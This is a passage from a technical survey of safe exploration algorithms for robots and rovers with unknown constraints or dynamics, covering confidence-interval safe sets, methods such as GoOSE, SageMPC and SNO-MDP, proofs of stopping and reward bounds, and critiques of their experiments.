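To make this precise, let w(x, u) be the width of the model's interval at state x and action u, taking the widest interval if the state has several coordinates. Let d_h be the distance between the planned and the real state after h steps. L limits how fast the next state can change with the present one when the rover follows the policy, L_w does the same for w, and the noise is never larger than η. Suppose, for contradiction, that w stays below some ε_c along the whole real path. At the planned state, w is then below ε_c + L_w·d_h, which also limits how much the planned model and f* can disagree there. Hence

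d_{h+1} ≤ (L + L_w)·d_h + ε_c + η.

Both paths start at the same state, so d_h never exceeds A·(ε_c + η), where

A = 1 + (L + L_w) + (L + L_w)² + … + (L + L_w)^(H_c−1).

The plan contained a state where w was at least ε_d. At the corresponding real state, w is therefore at least ε_d − L_w·A·(ε_c + η). Setting

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·A·(ε_c + η)

makes this at least ε_c, which contradicts the assumption. Every run therefore includes at least one transition where the interval was at least ε_c wide.

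The information argument then works as before. The algorithm stops within n* rounds, where n* is the largest n that satisfies

n/(β_n·γ_n) ≤ C₁/ε_c², with C₁ = 8H_c/log(1 + H_c·σ⁻²).

C₁ replaces C because the rover updates the model only after each run ends, so later readings in a run may partly repeat earlier ones. When H_c = 1, the two constants are equal. Exploration takes at most n*·H_c time steps, and γ_n now measures the information from all transitions in n runs.

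With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never breaks a constraint. By the end, it has also certified every policy that is safe under f* with a margin of ε, if a continuous path of such policies connects that policy to those already certified. The rover may first need a few extra steps to reach the policy's starting state. The theorem assumes that the rover has a safe region to return to and can move between any two states within it.

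### From ε_c to ε, and the limit set by noise

The theorem uses three tolerances. ε_c is the smallest width that makes a transition informative, ε_d is the width the planner searches for, and ε is the margin allowed in the final guarantee. The user can choose ε_c freely, and the other two follow from it. Without noise, and for policies whose actions change no faster than the state does, ε must exceed 4·A·ε_d.

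If L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and H_c = 10, then A is about 15.9. With an ε_c of 1 millimetre, ε_d is 2.6 millimetres and ε has to be more than 16 centimetres. So if a rover learns the sand to within a millimetre, the theorem guarantees that it will certify the routes that stay more than 16 centimetres from every obstacle. It may also certify routes that pass closer, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Noise sets a lower limit on ε that more data can't remove. It can push the rover up to η off course at each step, and L and L_w then magnify the error over the rest of the run. Even as ε_c approaches zero, ε_d can't fall below L_w·A·η. With η = 1 millimetre in the same example, ε must exceed about 12.5 centimetres. Halving the noise halves this limit, but a longer plan raises it sharply, to about 1.5 metres with H_c = 20. To certify tight manoeuvres, an engineer would do better to shorten the plan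 or reduce the noise than to collect more data.

### How the cost grows with dimension

The bounds so far are upper limits on the number of readings. Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound, by considering a very easy case. The next state depends only on the action, the reward is the next state itself, and the constraints are too loose to matter. Finding the best action then means finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy readings, and known results give the minimum number of readings for that. If ε is the allowed shortfall in reward and the unknown function has d inputs, the number must grow at least as fast as

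(σ²/ε²)·(log(B/ε))^(d/2) for the squared exponential kernel,

(σ²/ε²)·(B/ε)^(d/ν) for a Matérn kernel, where a higher ν means a smoother function.

(The theorem gives the number of state dimensions in place of d, but its proof uses the number of inputs.) An algorithm that guarantees near-optimal reward has to handle this easy case too, so it needs at least this many readings in the worst case. The bound doesn't measure how many extra readings are needed to stay safe, because in this case staying safe requires none.

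For the squared exponential kernel, the upper bound has the same form with an exponent of 2d instead of d/2. The table shows the factors that multiply 1/ε² when B = 1 and ε = 0.01. It leaves out the constants, so only the growth down each column is meaningful.

| Inputs d | Squared exponential, lower bound | Squared exponential, upper bound | Matérn with ν = 5/2, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 450 | 40 |
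| 4 | 21 | 200,000 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 98 | 91 million | 63,000 |

Prajapat and colleagues describe their exploration strategy as close to optimal for some kernels. This is fair for the squared exponential kernel as ε shrinks with d fixed, because the two bounds then differ only by powers of a logarithm. But with six inputs, those powers leave the bounds far apart.

The gap is wider for Matérn kernels. By the standard estimate, γ_n and β_n both grow like n^(d/(2ν+d)), ignoring logarithms. Their product grows more slowly than n only if d is less than 2ν. With ν = 5/2 and two inputs, halving ε multiplies the upper bound by about 25 and the lower bound by about 7. With four inputs, the factors are about 260,000 and 12. With five or more inputs, the estimate no longer shows that exploration ends. A rover's position, heading, speed command and steering command make five inputs, so in practice the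 guarantee depends on assuming very smooth dynamics or on knowing that some inputs don't matter.

### A separate limit on computing reachable sets

Planning with uncertain dynamics also involves working out where the system might end up, and this has a cost of its own. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study a common way of doing this: pick starting states at random, simulate each one for a time T, and estimate the reachable set from the endpoints. They ask how many simulations it takes to get within a distance r of the true set. For a system with n state dimensions whose velocity changes by at most L per unit of distance, the answer in the worst case is of the order of

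(e^(LT)/r)^n,

up to logarithmic factors. No method that uses only independent random endpoints can do better. Halving r with six state dimensions therefore takes about 64 times as many simulations.

These results are about estimating reachable sets, not safe exploration. The dynamics are fixed, there is no constraint to respect, and a bad simulation damages nothing. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a planner that samples models instead of starting states. It bounds the amount of computation, but a real rover also has to take readings.

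In tests on a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the starting states adaptively, using earlier endpoints to look for gaps in the estimate. The lower bound doesn't cover this method. Their fitted error rates imply the following costs:

| State dimensions | Simulations needed to halve the error, random starts | Simulations needed to halve the error, adaptive starts |
|---|---|---|
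| 4 | 12 times as many | 7 times as many |
| 6 | 27 times as many | 13 times as many |
| 8 | 65 times as many | 23 times as many |

Choosing the starts well helps considerably, but the cost still rises steeply with dimension.

The constant L is pessimistic because it treats converging trajectories as if they spread apart. A follow-up by Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, replaces L with a constant μ that can be negative. When trajectories converge, the factor e^(μT) shrinks as the horizon T grows, so the estimate needs fewer samples. When they spread apart, the number of samples still grows exponentially with the horizon. In the worst case, it also grows exponentially with the state dimension, whether or not trajectories converge. A controller that pulls the rover back towards its planned path can therefore reduce the number of samples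 needed to look further ahead, but it doesn't remove the worst-case growth with dimension.

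## Using the optimistic set to choose what to explore

The sampling rules so far keep the rover measuring until it knows the constraint or the dynamics to within the tolerance everywhere it can safely go. This makes sense for building a complete map, but most of the readings are wasted if the rover only has to find one good rock. Turchetta and colleagues give an example using StageOpt, a successor to SafeOpt that first expands the safe set and then optimises inside it. StageOpt keeps measuring near the safety limit even though the best option is already known to be safe.

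The outer set shows when further exploration is pointless. Suppose each state has a known reward and the rover has to end up at the safe state with the highest one. Let J^p, J* and J^o be the highest rewards in the pessimistic, true and optimistic sets. Because each set contains the one before it,

J^p ≤ J* ≤ J^o.

The rover can already achieve J^p, and no amount of exploration will get it more than J^o. If the two are equal, it can stop exploring, even if the gap between the sets is still large. Otherwise, it gives up at most J^o − J^p by stopping now.

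Suppose the best rock in S^p is worth 6 and the gap contains rocks worth 4, 5 and 9. Only the rock worth 9 could change the decision. If new readings certify it, J^p rises to 9, and if they rule it out, J^o falls to 6. Either way, the rover can stop exploring without learning whether the other two rocks are safe. It may still have to explore worthless ground if the only route to the rock worth 9 crosses it.

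With the ε-optimistic set, the optimistic optimum J^o is taken only over states that are safe with a margin of at least ε. The pessimistic optimum J^p can then be higher than J^o, so algorithms stop when J^p is at least as high as J^o.

### GoOSE step by step

GoOSE leaves the choice of what to try to an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety, which Turchetta and colleagues call the oracle. It might be an optimiser looking for the best controller settings. GoOSE adds the safety checks:

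1. The oracle suggests a point x* from S^o.
2. If x* is in S^p, the learner tries it, the oracle receives the result, and the process returns to step 1.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE picks a target in the gap that matters for x*, and measures q at a point in S^p that could certify the target.
4. GoOSE recomputes both sets. If x* is now in S^p, the learner tries it. If x* has dropped out of S^o, the oracle has to suggest something else. If neither has happened, GoOSE repeats step 3.

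The third step needs a heuristic function to rank the possible targets. For a rover, a target could rank higher the shorter the path from it to x* through S^o. For a target z, GoOSE then looks for points x in S^p whose intervals are wider than ε and where u_n(x) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0. A high enough measurement at such a point would immediately certify z as safe. GoOSE picks the highest-ranked target that has at least one such point. Among that target's points, it measures the one with the widest interval. Shinde and colleagues choose targets in much the same way for a rover that may slip.

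In the row of nine cells, suppose the oracle suggests cell 8 and the heuristic ranks cells by how close they are to it. After the reading at cell 0, S^p contains cells 0 and 1, and S^o contains all nine. The upper bound at cell 1 is 3.1, so a reading there could certify cell 4 at best. No other reading could certify anything closer to cell 8, so cell 4 becomes the target and the rover measures cell 1. For the same reason, it then measures cell 2 and cell 3. The reading at cell 3 removes cells 4 to 8 from S^o, so the oracle must now choose from cells 0 to 3. If the oracle had suggested cell 1 at the start, GoOSE would have accepted the suggestion at once, and the rover would never have measured cells 2 and 3.

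If the heuristic ranks all targets equally, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does. The safety guarantee and the worst-case limit on the number of measurements hold for any heuristic. The limit is of the same kind as for full exploration, but GoOSE reaches it only if the oracle's suggestions require that many measurements. Turchetta and colleagues also prove that a deterministic oracle ends up making the same choices as if it had known a suitable safe set from the start. The oracle therefore keeps any performance guarantee it has on that set, apart from the extra safety measurements.

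### GoOSE's experiments

The first tests compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions, 40 of one variable and 10 of two. Each function served as both the objective and the constraint. GoOSE's oracle was GP-UCB, a standard optimiser that tries the point with the highest upper bound on the objective. Average regret, the shortfall from the best option a learner could safely reach, fell faster with GoOSE than with the other two methods. The paper plots these results but doesn't report numbers. The advantage was larger with two variables, where more of the safe set's boundary is irrelevant to the optimum.

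The next tests asked for a safe path to a goal on a grid. Over 800 random maps with sides of 20 to 90 cells, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many readings as GoOSE. Turchetta and colleagues then used real terrain from 16 places on Mars, with four pairs of start and goal on each map. They also tested SEO, a 2018 method that tries to maximise reward while it explores but can't guarantee to find a path when one exists. The table gives average results as a percentage of SafeMDP's:

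| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first path to the goal | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needs fewer readings than SEO but much more driving, because SEO plans for the length of the route and GoOSE's heuristic in this test did not. For a real rover, driving may well use more resources than taking readings. Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking targets lower the farther they are from the rover.

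These experiments don't test the safety theorem, because they used a fixed multiplier of 3 and certified points by confidence intervals alone, without L. In the Mars experiments, the researchers also tuned the model for each map with 1,000 noisy readings from random locations, which they say could come from satellite images.

### Goals for continuous motion

In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat and colleagues apply the idea to vehicles. The user supplies a loss function, such as the squared distance to a chosen destination, and the vehicle has to reach the safe resting state with the lowest loss. A vehicle that only moves to the best certified state can get stuck at a local minimum when a little exploration would have opened a way past it.

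Before each measurement, the algorithm computes two goals. The optimistic goal is the resting state with the lowest loss that the vehicle could reach and return from while staying inside the ε-optimistic set. The pessimistic goal is the lowest-loss resting state it could reach and return from while staying inside S^p. If the pessimistic goal's loss is no higher than the optimistic goal's, the vehicle drives to the pessimistic goal and stops exploring. Otherwise, of the certified places where the interval is still at least ε wide, it goes to the one closest to the optimistic goal, takes a reading and computes both goals again.

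Every reading passes the same width test as in full exploration, so the same limit n* on the number of readings applies. Excess loss is measured against the best state that is safe with a margin of ε. If no two states differ in loss by more than ρ̄, and each round takes at most T + T_c, the total excess loss is at most ρ̄·n*·(T + T_c). Dividing by the elapsed time τ shows that the average excess loss falls at least as fast as 1/τ.

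The full algorithm, SageMPC, replans immediately after each measurement, without first returning to the safe region. It always keeps a certified way back, and uses it if it can't find an informative place from its current position. In 40 simulated runs with a wheeled robot on ten random maps, every version reached the best safe position, and the versions that replanned immediately were faster. Restricting measurements to expanders helped less than it had in full exploration, since a robot heading for a goal mostly measures near the boundary anyway.

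A simulated car then drove on three harder maps. It made its way through a cluttered one. On another, the goal was unsafe, and the car settled at the best position it could reach without exploring the whole map. On the third, the map with the large obstacle mentioned earlier, it had to explore almost everything.

### Comparing rewards when the dynamics are unknown

When the dynamics are unknown, the rover can't be sure what reward a policy will earn, even if it knows the reward of every state, because it doesn't know which states the policy will lead to. SageDynX, the second algorithm in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, therefore compares optimistic and pessimistic rewards as well as optimistic and pessimistic safety.

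The optimistic reward J^o is the most that any policy in Π^{o,ε} could earn over H steps under any model in F_n. The calculation may pick the most favourable starting state in the safe region X_n and the most favourable model. For the pessimistic reward J^p, Prajapat and colleagues consider only policies that are safe under every model, compute the reward under the model's mean prediction, and subtract a penalty for the model's error. If the model's interval has the same width w throughout the plan, the penalty is

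L_r · w · [1 + (1 + L) + (1 + L + L²) + … + (1 + L + … + L^(H−1))],

where L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the state. For ten steps with L = 1, the bracket adds up to 55. If the reward drops by at most 1 per metre and w is 1 centimetre, the penalty is 0.55.

The algorithm stops when J^p ≥ J^o − Kε, where K is a constant. Until then, it looks for a policy that is safe under every model, passes through at least one informative state, and serves the task, for example by staying close to the optimistic path. The system follows this policy until it records an informative transition, then updates the model and plans again from its current state.

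The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a constraint, the algorithm stops within n* model updates, and the final policy π^r satisfies

J(π^r) ≥ max J(π*) − Kε,

with both rewards computed under f*. The maximum is over policies π* that start in X_n, are safe under f* with a margin of ε, and connect to the certified policies through other policies of this kind. The reason is again that J^p is a lower bound on what the chosen policy will earn and J^o is an upper bound on what any of the competing policies could earn.

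The guarantee allows a shortfall of more than ten times ε, because K is greater than 10, and noise limits how small ε can be. The theorem covers only rewards over H steps. It also assumes that the model of the dynamics is already accurate to within ε_c inside X_n, which the theorem on full exploration doesn't require.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one, a drone with six state variables had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances. In the other, a car with four state variables had to follow a racing line without leaving the track. One baseline used only its initial data. Another explored first, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, and then tried to follow the path. The researchers measured regret by the distance at each step from a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX's cumulative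 regret was about a tenth of the baselines' on both tasks.

Part of this difference comes from using regret as the measure. Every step the two-stage baseline spends exploring adds to its regret, even if it follows the path equally well afterwards, and the researchers fixed the length of its exploration in advance. The test shows the benefit of stopping exploration early when performance during learning matters, but it is weaker evidence of which method ends up with the better controller.

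Some algorithms instead add an exploration bonus to the reward, and the user has to tune its size. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) examines the effect of this choice on the SOOPER algorithm in a simulated cart-pole swing-up task. Regret is lowest with an intermediate bonus, since one that is too large can cause excessive exploration and one that is too small can cause too little. Comparing J^p with J^o avoids this tuning because the rule stops exploration once it can no longer bring a significant gain.

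### Early stopping in SNO-MDP

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, by Akifumi Wachi and Yanan Sui, deals with a rover on a grid where the safety and reward of unvisited places are unknown. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands S^p and then collects reward inside it. It uses a test called ES² to determine when to switch.

ES² solves an imaginary problem in which the rover may go anywhere in S^o. States in the gap get the upper bound on their reward, and states in S^p get the lower bound. These bounds favour leaving S^p as much as the data allow. If the best policy for the imaginary problem never leads out of S^p from any state inside it, further expansion can't be worthwhile, and the rover stops expanding. Wachi and Sui prove that the policy it then follows is close to optimal with high probability.

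If S^o starts at the seed, though, ES² could end the search before S^o has grown far enough to include a valuable rock. Starting S^o from the whole map avoids this.

ES² can also keep the rover exploring for a long time, because it treats every state in S^o as if it were safe. A variant called P-ES² multiplies the value of moving to a state by the probability that the state is safe. This variant keeps the safety guarantee but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward, and an example suggests why. Suppose the rover is on certified ground with a reward of 5 per step, next to an uncertified cell that could give 6, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Staying is worth 50 and moving is worth up to 60, so ES² keeps exploring. P-ES² applies the probability p again at every step the rover spends in the new cell, although the rover only has to find out once whether the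 cell is safe. Moving is then worth 6p/(1 − 0.9p), which exceeds 50 only if p is above 98%.

In practice, stopping sooner paid off slightly. Wachi and Sui simulated a rover on a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain with a slope limit of 25 degrees. They measured reward as a fraction of what a rover with full knowledge would collect:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
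| SEO | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action. Reward accumulated over the whole episode, so time spent exploring counted against a method here too.

### Full exploration at low computing cost

CoLSafe-MDP, the algorithm of Murali and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. It uses S^o to find certified states from which one move leads into the gap, but it doesn't check whether the gap contains anything valuable. It keeps exploring until the intervals throughout S^p are narrow enough, and relies on its weighted average of nearby readings so that each update takes little computation.

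Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP using ES² on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, where about a sixth of the cells were unsafe. CoLSafe-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing time, against 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. CoLSafe-MDP had no safety violations, and SNO-MDP had one while expanding its safe set. The policy CoLSafe-MDP learned also had a higher mean reward, 0.981 against 0.567.

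ES² is designed to make SNO-MDP stop expanding its certified set, so the size of that set is a poor measure of success when comparing the two methods. The reported sizes are also unreliable, because the paper reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP on a 40-by-40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells.

The single violation is weak evidence against Gaussian processes, because Murali and colleagues set the baseline's confidence parameter to 4.1 by hand. SNO-MDP's formula takes the square root of this parameter, so the multiplier was about 2, and the tests of SafeOpt showed that a multiplier of that size can fail often. CoLSafe-MDP used the bounds from its own theorem, but with the same Lipschitz constant as on the randomly generated maps. The guarantee holds only if this constant is valid for the Martian terrain.

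The difference in computing time is more convincing, because the computation a Gaussian process needs grows quickly with the number of readings. However, Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more iterations, and saving ten seconds of computing matters little if a rover has to make several more drives across the crater.

### The cost of chasing optimistic goals

With a loose outer set, the rover pursues goals that turn out to be unsafe. Suppose the best certified rock is worth 6, and S^o contains ten better ones that the rover can't reach safely. It pursues the most valuable first, rules it out, turns to the second, and may go through all ten before it settles for the certified rock, which was available from the start. With GoOSE, a rejected suggestion also gives the oracle no information about the objective, because the learner never tries it.

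The algorithm can remove a distant rock from its goals only by showing that the rover can't reach it, because safe readings and a Lipschitz constant can never prove that the rock itself is unsafe. To show this, the rover has to lower the upper bound below ε along every edge of the certified ground from which a route might continue. A single narrow pass takes a few readings to rule out, but the rover may have to measure a long ridge from end to end.

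A cautious choice of B or L makes the problem worse because it widens the intervals, which raises J^o and lowers J^p. The rover then has more goals to pursue and a poorer alternative to compare them with.

The number of readings still can't exceed the limit for full exploration, provided that each one passes the same width test. But the distance between readings isn't limited. If the most promising goals lie at opposite ends of the map, the rover may cross the certified region repeatedly as its best goal changes. Prajapat and colleagues let the user consider travel time when choosing where to measure next. This can shorten the drives without affecting the guarantees, because they allow a reading at any certified place with a wide enough interval.

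## What it means when the two sets coincide

If the model is well-calibrated, the true safe set lies between S^p and S^o, so when those two sets are equal, it equals both. The learner then knows exactly which states are safe, but it may know little else. For an unknown constraint, it knows the sign of q everywhere but not the value. Bounds of 2 and 9 show that q is positive just as well as bounds of 5.0 and 5.1 do. For unknown dynamics, the models in F_n may still predict different end points for the rover. Equality only requires that, from every state, either one policy is safe under all the models or no policy is safe under any of them.

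The two sets can coincide exactly on a grid, where q may jump from 0.4 in one cell to −0.3 in the next. On a continuous domain, this would require knowing q exactly along the edge of the safe set. Suppose q falls through zero at a point x. The points just beyond x are unsafe, so their upper bounds must be negative, and by continuity u_n(x) can't be above zero. But x itself is safe, so l_n(x) must be at least zero. Both bounds must therefore be zero at x, which a finite number of noisy readings generally can't achieve.

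### Coincidence up to a tolerance

Prajapat and colleagues prove what finite noisy data can achieve instead when the constraint is unknown and the motion is known. Write R(S) for the set of states that a vehicle can reach from the known safe region and return from, within a fixed time T and without leaving S. With probability at least 1 − p, exploration ends after a finite number of readings with

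R({q ≥ ε}) ⊆ R({u_n ≥ ε}) ⊆ R({l_n ≥ 0}) ⊆ R({q ≥ 0}).

From left to right, the sets are the states safe with a margin of ε, the ε-optimistic set, the pessimistic set and the truly safe set. In the row of nine cells, if the rover can stop anywhere and ε is 0.25, the four sets end at positions 4.10, 4.32, 4.39 and 4.60.

The optimistic set normally contains the pessimistic one, because u_n is at least as high as l_n. This containment reverses when the interval is narrower than ε. In that case u_n − ε is below l_n, so any state that passes the ε-optimistic test also passes the pessimistic one. A state can also pass only the pessimistic test, as a slope with bounds of 0.2 and 0.9 does when ε = 1.

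The first and last inclusions hold from the start, because calibration guarantees that l_n ≤ q ≤ u_n. The middle one holds only after enough exploration. When the rover has just landed, the ε-optimistic set may cover the whole map while the pessimistic set is a small patch around the landing site.

### Why no path can cross the edge

Exploration stops when u_n − l_n < ε at every state in the certified set R({l_n ≥ 0}). As with expanders, the proof uses the boundary of this set. If some uncertified state x* were in the ε-optimistic set R({u_n ≥ ε}), the route there and back would cross the boundary at some point b with u_n(b) ≥ ε.

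At b, l_n is zero. If it were positive, it would also be positive a little beyond b, and the vehicle could have gone there and come back. If x* existed, the interval at b would therefore be at least ε wide, which contradicts the stopping rule, so x* can't exist.

The claim that l_n(b) = 0 depends on several assumptions, because certified ground can end for another reason, such as the time limit. If each trip may take an hour, the rover can't certify ground two hours away, however flat it is, but this does no harm because the same limit applies to the ε-optimistic set. Prajapat and colleagues therefore assume that every part of the edge of the certified ground is either an edge of {l_n ≥ 0} or a limit on where the vehicle could go and return from even if all the ground were safe.

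This controllability assumption rules out systems like the pendulum that can turn only one way. The pendulum's certified set can end where l_n is still positive, because the pendulum couldn't turn back from any point beyond that boundary. The interval between l_n and u_n there may be narrow while u_n is still above ε, so an optimistic path can still cross the boundary.

Prajapat and colleagues show that locally controllable systems satisfy the assumption. In these systems, small changes to the controls can take the vehicle from any state near the start of a trajectory to any state near its end, without straying far in between. Their proof assumes the controls have no limits, and to include limits they treat the control inputs as part of the state.

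Two further assumptions concern the shape of the sets. Each reachable-and-returnable set must be the closure of its interior, which rules out ground that narrows to a line with no width. The interior must also be connected near every point of the edge, which rules out two fields that touch at a single point. If all the ground the vehicle could ever reach consisted of two such fields, a path could cross between them at the point where they touch. That point is on the edge of everything reachable, so l_n needn't be zero there.

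The known safe region must also be connected, meaning that the vehicle can drive between any two points in it over certified ground within a fixed time. A single resting place meets this condition, but two landing sites separated by unexamined ground don't.

Like the argument for expanders, the proof also needs continuous ground, because a rover on a grid can step over the edge.

### What the learner can stop doing

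Once the middle inclusion holds, every trip to an uncertified state and back has to pass through a state with q < ε. Another measurement might certify more states, but a learner that knows q only to within ε can't count on it. To go further, the user has to choose a smaller ε and resume exploring with the data already collected.

The tolerance ε applies to the safety margin, so even a small ε can leave out a large area. Suppose the slope limit is 25 degrees and the only way onto a large plateau is a pass with a slope of 24.5 degrees. With ε = 1 degree, the rover may finish under the theorem without certifying any of the plateau. With ε = 0.4 degrees, it must certify the pass and everything beyond it that has the same margin, if it can get there and back in time. Prajapat and colleagues note that a larger ε speeds up exploration but may leave a smaller explored area.

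Exploration can also stop while the two sets still differ. Yang and colleagues call this stopping point an equilibrium between the safe region and the model. Reaching it doesn't imply that the learner has found the whole safe set.

### How much reward the worst case costs

The chain of inclusions also limits what the rover loses by planning for the worst case. The best state in a larger set is at least as good as the best state in a smaller one. If J*_ε is the highest reward among states that are safe with a margin of ε, and J^o now refers to the ε-optimistic set, then

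J*_ε ≤ J^o ≤ J^p ≤ J*.

A planner that uses only certified ground therefore does at least as well as one that is given the exact q but keeps a margin of ε. Compared with a planner that is given q and keeps no margin, it can lose only what lies on ground with a margin smaller than ε, or what can be reached only by crossing such ground. The loss is usually small, but it could be large if the best rock is on the plateau behind the 24.5-degree pass.

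The goal-directed algorithm must eventually stop because, by the same inequalities, its stopping test J^p ≥ J^o holds once the ε-optimistic set fits inside the pessimistic one, if not earlier.

If the rover also has to learn the rewards, errors in its reward estimates add to the loss. Murali and colleagues prove that their final policy earns within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best policy restricted to the safe space, where β̄ is the error bound that exploration has to reach and γ is the factor by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. The optimistic reward for each step is at most 2β̄ too high, so over an endless run the errors add up to at most 2β̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2β̄/(1 − γ).

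More data can't reduce this loss bound to zero, because β̄ has to exceed the averaging error Lλ. In the experiments, L was 0.08, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99, so the bound on the total loss is always above 16, or 0.16 per step, compared with a mean reward of 0.981 on Martian terrain.

The proof also requires the best policy to visit only states certified as safe. The stopping rule checks how wide the intervals are in those states, but not whether the pessimistic and optimistic sets coincide. If a coarse grid keeps the rover from certifying a safe cell with a high reward, the bound doesn't cover the reward the rover loses by never visiting that cell.

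### The same result for policies

When the dynamics are unknown, the sets contain policies instead of states. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat and colleagues show that the corresponding chain is simplest when there is no noise and the model is exact inside the known safe region X_n. For policies connected to the certified ones, exploration then ends with

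Π^{*,ε} ⊆ Π^{o,ε} ⊆ Π^p ⊆ Π^*,

where Π^* contains the policies that are safe under f* with no margin. Calibration again gives the first and last inclusions, and exploration has to earn the middle one.

For the proof, suppose that a policy π^b just beyond the edge of the certified set is safe with a margin of ε/2 under at least one model but isn't safe under every model. Because the policies are connected, one can choose π^b so close to a certified policy π^p that their actions barely differ. Exploration has ended, so the model's intervals along π^p are narrower than ε_d, the width that the planner searches for. The policy π^b visits almost the same states, where the intervals are nearly as narrow.

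All the models in F_n therefore predict nearly the same path for π^b, and with a suitable ε, any two of these paths stay within ε/2 of each other. One path stays at least ε/2 inside the constraints, so none of the others can violate them. π^b is then safe under every model, which contradicts the assumption. For example, if ε is 20 centimetres and one model predicts that the rover will pass a rock with 10 centimetres to spare, no other model can predict a collision.

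This argument uses only half of the margin. The other half is needed because the rover may be elsewhere in X_n when exploration ends, and noise can make it arrive slightly off target when it drives to the policy's starting state. The general theorem is therefore that for every connected policy in Π^{*,ε}, the rover has a certified policy that first drives to the original policy's starting state and then follows the original policy.

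The restriction to connected policies can exclude harmless ones. For example, a route might leave the landing site, circle a large boulder and return. Gradually shrinking this route until it stays near the landing site would make it cross the boulder at some point. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the rover will certify the full circuit, even if it has already driven safely up both sides. The rover may still certify it if the model is accurate enough along the way.

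The reward guarantee is also weaker than when the constraint is unknown but the motion is known. It allows the reward to be up to Kε below that of the best connected policy with a margin of ε. With known motion, the best certified state has no such shortfall.

### What agreement doesn't show

The rover can find the safe set without an accurate model, even of the ground it has certified. If it measured only at expanders, the intervals in the interior may still be wide. This matters if the engineers later change the constraint. A slope that the model puts between 18 and 22 degrees is safe with a limit of 25 degrees, but if the engineers lower the limit to 20, its safety is undecided again. Similarly, a model of the dynamics may be wrong by 20 centimetres in the middle of a plain without affecting safety, although the rover would need a more accurate one to place an instrument on a rock.

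The sets may also agree only on the part of the map connected to the seed. Safe ground on the far side of a crater is missing from both R({u_n ≥ ε}) and R({l_n ≥ 0}) if no safe route leads there. The sets would agree even though the rover has no information about that ground, and a second rover that landed there would need its own safe seed.

Agreement between the two sets is not evidence that the model is well calibrated. The proof that no path can cross the edge uses the widths of the intervals and the continuity of the bounds, but not the true value of q. Exploration can therefore make the two sets coincide even if the intervals are wrong. For example, suppose the assumed norm bound B is too small, and the model puts q between 0.1 and 0.3 on a slope where it is actually −0.5. Both S^p and S^o then contain the slope, and the rover may tip over on it.

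Overconfidence makes the sets coincide sooner because the intervals start out narrower. At the extreme, a model that gives a single prediction with no error bound has l_n = u_n everywhere, so its two sets coincide before the rover takes any readings, however wrong the predictions are. If the sets coincide much earlier than expected, the engineers should check the assumed B or L before they trust the result.

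## When exploration stops before the whole safe set is found

A learner can run out of useful measurements while part of the safe set is still uncertified. For unknown dynamics, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the way the safe zone and the model depend on each other. The system can collect data only inside the zone, so a larger zone leads to a more accurate model. A more accurate model predicts fewer dangerous next states, which enlarges the zone. The zone and the model improve each other until neither can improve further.

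### The least uncertain model

A feasible zone, as before, is a set of state-action pairs that the system never has to leave. Suppose the system has tried every pair in a feasible zone Z, without noise. Yang and colleagues then remove next states from the initial model F_0 by two rules:

1. For a pair inside Z, keep only the next state that the system actually reached.
2. For any other pair (x, u), keep a next state x′ only if some complete function leads from (x, u) to x′, changes no faster than L allows, and everywhere else predicts next states that the model still contains.

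The least uncertain model is the result of applying the rules until they can remove nothing more. If F_0 is well-calibrated and L is valid, the rules never remove a true next state, because f* is itself the kind of function the second rule requires.

A zone and a model are in equilibrium if the zone is the largest feasible one under the model and the model is the least uncertain one under the zone.

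### Growing the zone and the model together

The algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), uses the risky Bellman equation to compute the largest feasible zone under the current model. It then tries every state-action pair in that zone, prunes the model, and repeats.

Pruning only removes next states, so the model never gets more uncertain. A zone that is feasible under one model stays feasible when pruning removes some of the model's next states, so each new zone contains the previous one. A finite grid has finitely many next states to remove, so eventually a round changes nothing, and the zone and the model are in equilibrium. Yang and colleagues also prove that pruning F_0 once, with the final zone, gives the same model as pruning it round by round.

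Suppose a rover drives along a shelf beside a cliff and stops at 100 positions, one metre apart. At each position the sand drags it sideways, and there is room for 30 centimetres of drag. The true drag is 10 centimetres at the first position and 15 at all the others, but the rover knows only the first value. If it assumes that the drag changes by at most 15 centimetres per metre, the drag at the second position is at most 25, so the rover can go there. It measures 15, so the drag at the third position is at most 30, and the rover continues this way to the end of the shelf.

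If the rover instead assumes that drag changes by at most 20 centimetres per metre, the second position just passes, with a drag of at most 30 centimetres. The upper bound at the third is 35 centimetres, which is too high, so the rover stops with 2% of the shelf certified. Both assumptions are valid, since the true drag never changes by more than 5 centimetres per metre.

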